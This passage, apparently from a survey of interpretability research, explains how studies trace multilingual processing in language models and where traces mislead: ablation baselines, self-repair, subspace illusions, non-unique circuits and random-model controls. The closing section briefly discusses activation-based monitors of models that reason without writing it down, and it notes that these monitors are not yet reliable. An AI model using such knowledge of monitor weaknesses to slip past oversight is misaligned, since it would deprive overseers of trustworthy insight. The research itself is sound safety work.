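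A neuron active on 60 per cent of Chinese tokens and 10 per cent each of French and English tokens has shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which give an entropy of 0.74. A neuron equally active in all three languages would have an entropy of 1.10. Activity on 6, 1 and 1 per cent of tokens would also give 0.74, so Tang and colleagues excluded neurons with low activity in every language. They selected from the rest the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy. This cutoff is arbitrary, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses values from 1 to 5 per cent.

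In the largest Llama 2, the method found about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first and last layers. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. This resembles the later finding that dominant languages have fewer frequently active features near the output.

Tang and colleagues then set the Chinese neurons to zero. GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese replies, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. One reply became a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters, English sentences and stray Latin letters. The average rating of French replies also fell, from 4.19 to 3.56, so the neurons did not affect only Chinese. The model's Chinese replies depended heavily on these neurons, but the damage to them doesn't show that the neurons control only the language of a reply.

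Some of the neurons may respond to a script. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same, which they attribute to shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy method to neurons and sparse features, and argues in its title that script matters more than linguistic structure. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that neurons that move activations towards an output language are mostly specific to one language, while those that move activations from an input language towards a shared space are mostly not.

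### Changing the language without harming the content

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether language-specific neurons could help models apply skills learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in each of the other languages while fixing that language's neurons at certain values.

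Setting Llama's entropy-selected neurons to their average values changed accuracy by at most one point when the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. But when it answered questions about Chinese passages, exact matches fell from 56 to 10 per cent, though many answers still overlapped with the correct ones. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also carry information needed for the task.

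They also report that setting the neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text without a comparable loss on the tasks. That is true of the sentence judgements, but exact matches on the Chinese passages fell from 56 to 33 per cent. With a second selection method, which chose largely different neurons, exact matches fell only to 55 per cent. So the harm to content depends on which neurons the researchers call language-specific.

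Nie and colleagues had more success by looking for neurons involved in a specific failure, replying in the wrong language. They calculated how much each neuron raised the probability of the wrong-language token, then compared Llama 3 8B with its multilingual-tuned version. For each language, they set to zero the 100 neurons whose importance by this measure fell most after tuning. Across 14 languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 36 to 78 per cent. Zeroing the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the important ones left the share at 36 per cent.

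This intervention did little measurable harm. Accuracy on the sentence-judgement task fell from 46.4 to 44.9 per cent, and accuracy in recognising sentiment barely changed. The edited replies were slightly more predictable to a separate language model, which suggests they were fluent, but these measurements don't show whether the long replies still answered the users' questions. The method also needs an already corrected model for comparison, and it worked much worse in Korean, where only 40 per cent of lines were in the right language.

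Changing a small set of units may not always be enough to switch the language of a reply. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer switched 76 to 97 per cent of replies to English by changing whole activations at the layer where English first appeared. Changing up to 100 selected sparse features left English at 0 to 5 per cent of replies. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding one direction to the activations reliably changed the output language, but removing it didn't erase all information about language. The best layer varied with the model and the pair of languages, which is a reason to doubt that every model chooses a language at one fixed place.

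### Copying before translating

To see how translation develops, Körner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with half of the text in English. They saved a version after every 185 million tokens of training, 200 in all, and prompted each one in the same format as the "fleur" example. The final version translated 32.1 per cent of words correctly.

The model learned to copy first. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens of training, up to 56 per cent of its replies were words wrongly copied from the solved examples or copies of the word it had to translate. It first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations at around 11 billion tokens of training.

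The researchers followed the competition between copying and translating through the layers with the margin

> mⱼ = log Pⱼ(translation) − log Pⱼ(source word)

where each term is the length-adjusted score. A falling margin means that a layer favours copying. The clearest falls came between layers 7 and 8 and between layers 12 and 13, and as training went on, most other layers moved further towards the translation.

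The margin didn't always predict the reply. When a correct translation shared tokens with the source word, the late layers lowered its score, but the model still output it. A falling score in the lens therefore doesn't mean the model won't output the word. The scores also depend on the script, which makes them hard to compare between languages such as French and Chinese.

As a causal test, the researchers replaced the finished model's six middle layers with those from versions earlier in training, keeping its first ten and last eight layers. With middle layers from the version trained on 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90 per cent of the finished model's accuracy, well above the earlier version's own accuracy. That version's middle layers could already support translation, but its surrounding layers were not yet good enough to use them.

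The early layers seem to matter at least as much as the last layers in this failure. In the first half of training, replacing the early and middle layers with fully trained ones helped about as much as replacing the early and late layers. Replacing only the middle layers gave no improvement. Halving certain attention parameters in the first three layers also reduced copying, while lowering translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. A model can therefore write the wrong word because its early layers promote copying, even if its middle layers can translate.

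### Answer ranks in multilingual reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a reply can contain hundreds of tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether such models find the answer internally before they write it. They gave the same 250 school maths problems in 11 languages to three reasoning models based on Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the written reasoning short at various points, and asked for the answer immediately.

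If a(r) is the accuracy after a fraction r of the reasoning, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the answer has already appeared in the text, the latent reasoning score is

> LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

If the model solves 60 per cent of the problems after 30 per cent of the reasoning, and has already written the answer in a fifth of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, to the score. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On much harder competition problems, it scored 0.06 in English.

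Some of the early answers come from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the models had solved without any written reasoning and changed one number in each. Given ten attempts, the largest model still produced the old answer to 32 per cent of the English problems and 47 per cent of the Japanese ones. About a tenth of the changes left the correct answer the same, so these figures slightly overstate the effect.

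To compare the models' internal processing, the researchers used the logit lens to rank the first token of the correct answer at each layer. Within each model, the rank changed across layers in nearly the same way for all 11 languages, which they interpret as a sign of a largely language-independent mechanism.

The similar curves suggest that the answer becomes readable at similar depths. But the answer to each problem is the same number in every language, so the test doesn't cover choosing a word in the output language. The curves also can't show how the model reached the number, since different calculations could produce the same pattern near the end. And if a tokenizer splits 18 into digits, the first token is "1", which also begins 12 and 150. Problems with words as answers would show whether the curves separate when the model has to answer in a particular language.

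Liu and colleagues also argue that the shared process is centred on English, because activations in languages with a lot of training data, such as German and Chinese, were the most similar to the English ones. German activations were similar to the English ones even on problems the model got wrong, so a shared correct answer doesn't explain the similarity. But similarity is symmetric, and English also has a lot of training data, so well-represented languages may simply resemble one another. The researchers compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, which included Swahili and Telugu. Comparing German separately with French, Spanish and Chinese would show whether English has a special role.

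## How far a trace can be trusted

Liu and colleagues found similar curves for 11 languages, but different calculations could have produced them. Interventions can also mislead. A patch can change the reply through a path the model doesn't normally use, and a reply can stay the same after researchers remove a component the model was using. Most demonstrations of these problems used English prompts, but the causes aren't specific to English.

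### Necessity, sufficiency, completeness and faithfulness

A trace usually consists of a list of components, such as attention heads or sparse features, and a description of what they do. Barez and colleagues define two scores for testing the list:

> necessity = 1 − M(listed components replaced) / M(original run)
>
> sufficiency = M(all other components replaced) / M(original run)

M measures the behaviour, for example by how far the score of 花 exceeds those of other candidates. Researchers replace a component by overwriting its activations with reference values, such as averages over many prompts.

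Suppose heads A and B both bring FLOWER to the last position on the "fleur" prompt, and later layers need only one copy. Component C carries the instruction to reply in Chinese. M is 6 if both FLOWER and the instruction arrive, and 0 otherwise.

| Components in the trace | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

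Head A has a necessity of 0 although the model uses it. A trace with A and C gets perfect scores but is incomplete because it leaves out B. Without A, the full model still answers 花, but the components remaining in the trace can't produce it.

Completeness also depends on how many prompts the trace accounts for. Barez and colleagues measure this by coverage, the share of prompts on which changing the listed components has a noticeable effect. A trace of "fleur" might cover most prompts about nouns but very few about verbs.

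They also define specificity as the effect on the behaviour of interest divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If removing C lowers M by 6 when the model translates, by 6 when it repeats a Chinese word, and by 6 when it fills a gap in a Chinese sentence, C's specificity for translation is 6/18, or one third. So C is necessary for translating "fleur" but isn't specific to translation.

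A trace is faithful if it describes the computation the model performed. Perfect scores don't guarantee this, because they test the list and not the description. A researcher could list A, B and C correctly but wrongly claim that A carries the English word "flower" rather than the concept. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" in a narrower sense, for how closely a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions. The edges in attribution graphs did fairly well on such a test, but it can't show whether a feature labelled LARGE is labelled correctly.

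### Removing a component or replacing its content

The choice of reference values can reverse the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to be part of how the model recalls capitals.

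But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, the lead didn't change. Their values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons evidently supply a signal the model needs to answer at all, and there is no sign that it contains anything about Paris in particular.

A neuron that is equally active on every French–Chinese prompt could look necessary for 花 in the same way. Copying its value from the "montagne" prompt would test whether it carries information about flowers. The same doubt applies to Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which zeroing Chinese neurons damaged Llama 2's Chinese replies. Giving those neurons the values they have on French text would better test whether they carry the choice of language.

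### Backup computation

In the toy example, head A looked idle because B was already supplying the same information. In real models, a backup may start working only after another component is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studied how language models recall facts, found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. Dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, can teach a network to compensate, but the effect also appeared in models trained without it, so dropout alone can't explain it.

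*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later components. The measure is

> self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 3 to the score of 花, but removing that contribution lowers the final score by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2, the amount that later parts of the model made up. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it only partly made up for the loss. Ablation therefore tends to underestimate what these heads contribute in an ordinary run.

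Some compensation doesn't require a second copy of the concept. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token. Suppose they cut the score of 花 by a third, from 9 to 6. If a researcher removes a head that contributed 3 of the original 9, the MLPs cut the remaining 6 to 4. The final score falls by 2 instead of 3, even though the MLPs carry no information about flowers.

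Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing direct and total effects, removing groups of components together, and checking what later layers do after an intervention. For example, they might remove the English part of Llama 2's middle activations to test whether the model translates through English. If the model still answered 花, it might not need English, or later layers might have rebuilt what the researchers removed. Reading those layers after the removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

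### Subspace illusions

Backup computation makes a used component look idle. Interventions on part of an activation can produce the opposite error, in which a direction looks important although the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, its hidden layer contains three numbers, (x, 0, x):

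- The *disconnected* number is x, but it has no effect on the output.
- The *dormant* number is always 0. If it were anything else, it would add twice its value to the output.
- The *used* number is x, and the network adds it to the output.

A researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant numbers.

| Run | Disconnected | Dormant | Used | Output |
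|---|---|---|---|---|
| receiving run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| donor run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The disconnected number differs by 4 between the runs. The patch splits this difference between two coordinates, adding 2 to each, which activates the dormant number. The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had copied the input. But the used number, through which the network normally works, is still 1.

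Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". To avoid the repeated name, the model uses information about which name came first. The researchers looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

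In the MLP of layer 8, patching the learned direction reduced the correct name's lead by an average of 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole MLP activation increased it by 8 per cent. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the learned direction, its effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction that carried the information should have kept most of its effect, as a direction that DAS found in the residual stream did. Its effect was 140.7 per cent before a similar removal and 127.5 per cent after.

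Alternatively, the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, rotating its three coordinates lets the "illusory" direction take the role of the faithful one. They answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have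 to mix activations from different components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, partly avoid the argument over definitions by asking why patching part of an activation so often has more effect than patching the whole. They proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts and each is patched separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole. This holds to first order, which means it ignores terms that matter only for large changes. In GPT-2's MLP, the whole had an effect of −8 per cent and the learned direction 46.7 per cent, so the rest should have had an effect of about −55 per cent. A part has more effect than the whole exactly when the rest has a negative effect, whether or not that part isolates a concept.

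Training a direction to have the largest effect tends to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz showed this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the prompt. On film reviews, a direction learned by DAS changed the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as much as replacing the prompt did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead, most of the excess disappeared in this model and 13 others.

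A good safeguard is to report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any part of it. Most of the multilingual interventions are less likely to inflate the effect, because the researchers took directions from averages, sparse features or lens vectors and didn't train them to change the reply. But increasing a direction's strength until the reply changes, as researchers did with the synonym features in Haiku, also selects for a large effect.

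### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. A circuit can pass every test and still not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to check the possible explanations one by one, and found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without any errors.
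- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Different algorithms matched the activations perfectly in intervention tests.
- A single algorithm matched several different subspaces equally well.

If the same holds for translation, an algorithm that passes through English and one that passes through a neutral concept could both fit the same patching results. New interventions might distinguish them, but only if the two algorithms would produce different replies under those interventions.

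Large models have too many components to test every combination, but Yavuz tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps. For instance, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

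Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to reverse the preference in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference, so a researcher who had found only one might have mistaken it for the only mechanism. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

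The neurons also carried less specific content than the replies suggest. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the final answer's lead, so part of the original effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

Different wording can also change a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study in which different templates for the "Mary and John" task led to systematically different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same problem with paraphrased prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the method of analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that differing circuits may not just be different views of one computation.

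When a French prompt and its Chinese translation produce different circuits, the difference may come from the language or only from the phrasing, since two French phrasings of the same question might produce circuits that differ just as much. Tracing several phrasings in each language would show how much of the variation between Haiku's three graphs for the opposite of "small" comes from the language. An explanation is safest when it relies on components that recur across phrasings, random seeds and reasonable settings.

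### Scores on untrained models

A randomly initialized model has the same architecture as a trained model but random weights. It is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing, so any pattern it shows must come from the architecture, the input or the method of measurement. The control tasks used to check probes have a similar purpose, but they randomize the labels instead of the weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations and how interpretable their features were. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, the random models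 scored about as well as the trained ones.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, though the trained models' features may still be meaningful. Random networks can score high without having learned anything, probably because they still give different tokens different vectors. A feature in such a network may respond only to the token "flower". The description "active on the word flower" would then be accurate, even though the network has no concept FLOWER.

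Other measures distinguish trained models from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders for the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained version did significantly better on most tests that use labelled properties, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random version scored higher on one test, but *SAEBench* cautions that this comparison may be misleading, because probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with.

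A feature's effects on the output may be more informative than the texts that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used another baseline, an autoencoder with random directions, whose features had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers. This supports judging a FLOWER feature by what changes when researchers strengthen it as well as by which texts activate it.

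Some of the multilingual results would benefit from a random-model baseline. If the architecture inherently separates languages, as Kim and Lee suggest, their probes should also work on a random model. A random model could also help show how much of the feature overlap between translated paragraphs comes from shared names and numbers.

### Deciding which language a readout counts as

The activations contain no language labels. Researchers decide which words to look for, which translations to accept, and which language each token belongs to. Suppose a lens gives these invented probabilities on the "fleur" prompt: 0.30 for 花, 0.25 for "flower", 0.15 for the fragment "fl", 0.15 for the Spanish "flor", and 0.15 for unrelated tokens. Four reasonable scoring rules give different results:

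| Rule | English | Comparison | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one whole word per language | 0.25 | Chinese 0.30 | Chinese |
| "fl" also counts as English | 0.40 | Chinese 0.30 | English |
| 花 counts half as Chinese, half as Japanese | 0.25 | Chinese 0.15 | English |
| English against all other languages together | 0.25 | others 0.45 | others |

The model is the same in every row. A more accurate lens wouldn't remove the problem, because the disagreement is over how to classify the lens's output.

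Choosing which concepts to test can favour English before anyone runs the model. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words whose English translations were single tokens, and Bafna and colleagues started from 400 English words. These were sensible ways to make the replies easy to score, but they leave out concepts that English expresses with a phrase or doesn't distinguish. Such a list could include the Japanese 兄 (older brother) only as "brother", so a lens reading of "brother" would count as a complete match. With a list built from Japanese kinship terms, the same reading might count as an error.

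Researchers who use a language model to judge translations must also choose how loose a match to accept. In Schut and colleagues' study, GPT-4o accepted some loose English synonyms. A judge that accepts loose matches in English should also check for equally loose ones in German and Spanish, because otherwise English has more chances to match.

Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the lists and rules before they read any activations, then reporting the results under several rules. They can also build part of the list from a language other than English. If English leads under every reasonable rule, the finding probably reflects the model rather than the choice of rule. But the readings don't support a claim about the model's language if the leading language changes from rule to rule, as it does in the table.

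### Testing a multilingual trace

Suppose researchers have used French and Chinese prompts to find a middle-layer direction that seems to carry FLOWER in any language. They could test the claim in this order, which starts with the cheaper checks:

1. Establish a baseline. Repeat the measurement on a randomly initialized copy of the model, with random directions of the same length, and with mismatched translations such as "fleur" and 雪 (snow). If the results hardly change, the original measurement can't support the claim.
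2. Read the same activations with a second method that has different weaknesses. A lens depends on the output vocabulary, for example, whereas a probe depends on its labelled examples.
3. Intervene in both directions. Put the FLOWER value into the "montagne" prompt and check whether 山 changes to 花, then put the MOUNTAIN value into the "fleur" prompt and check for the reverse. Keep the strengths within their normal range, and compare each effect with that of patching the whole activation.
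4. Move to held-out languages, meaning languages that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or strength. They should include a different script and a language such as Estonian, in which most words have several tokens.
5. Try natural text. Use ordinary sentences and requests without solved examples, and report how often the intervention works and what else it damages.

The second readout should work differently from the first. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens called the J++ lens. The original averages derivatives over many positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the poor ones. It recovers intermediate concepts more reliably, so it would be a good replacement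 for the original. But because both lenses rely on averaged derivatives and the output vocabulary, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between a lens and a probe.

Written descriptions of activations could serve as a second readout, though they often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

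A failure at a late step doesn't necessarily refute the whole claim. If the direction works in French and Chinese but not in Estonian, the researchers may have found a representation that only some languages share. If it works on lists of words but not in sentences, its effect may depend on the solved examples. Brinkmann and colleagues' grammatical features were less reliable on ordinary sentences, so the last step is worth the effort.

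### Research priorities in December 2026

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was replacing ambitious reverse-engineering with work on specific problems and measurable progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens, now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but a complete account of this kind has proved difficult.

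One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anyone monitoring such a model therefore has to rely more on its activations. Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than complete explanations, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
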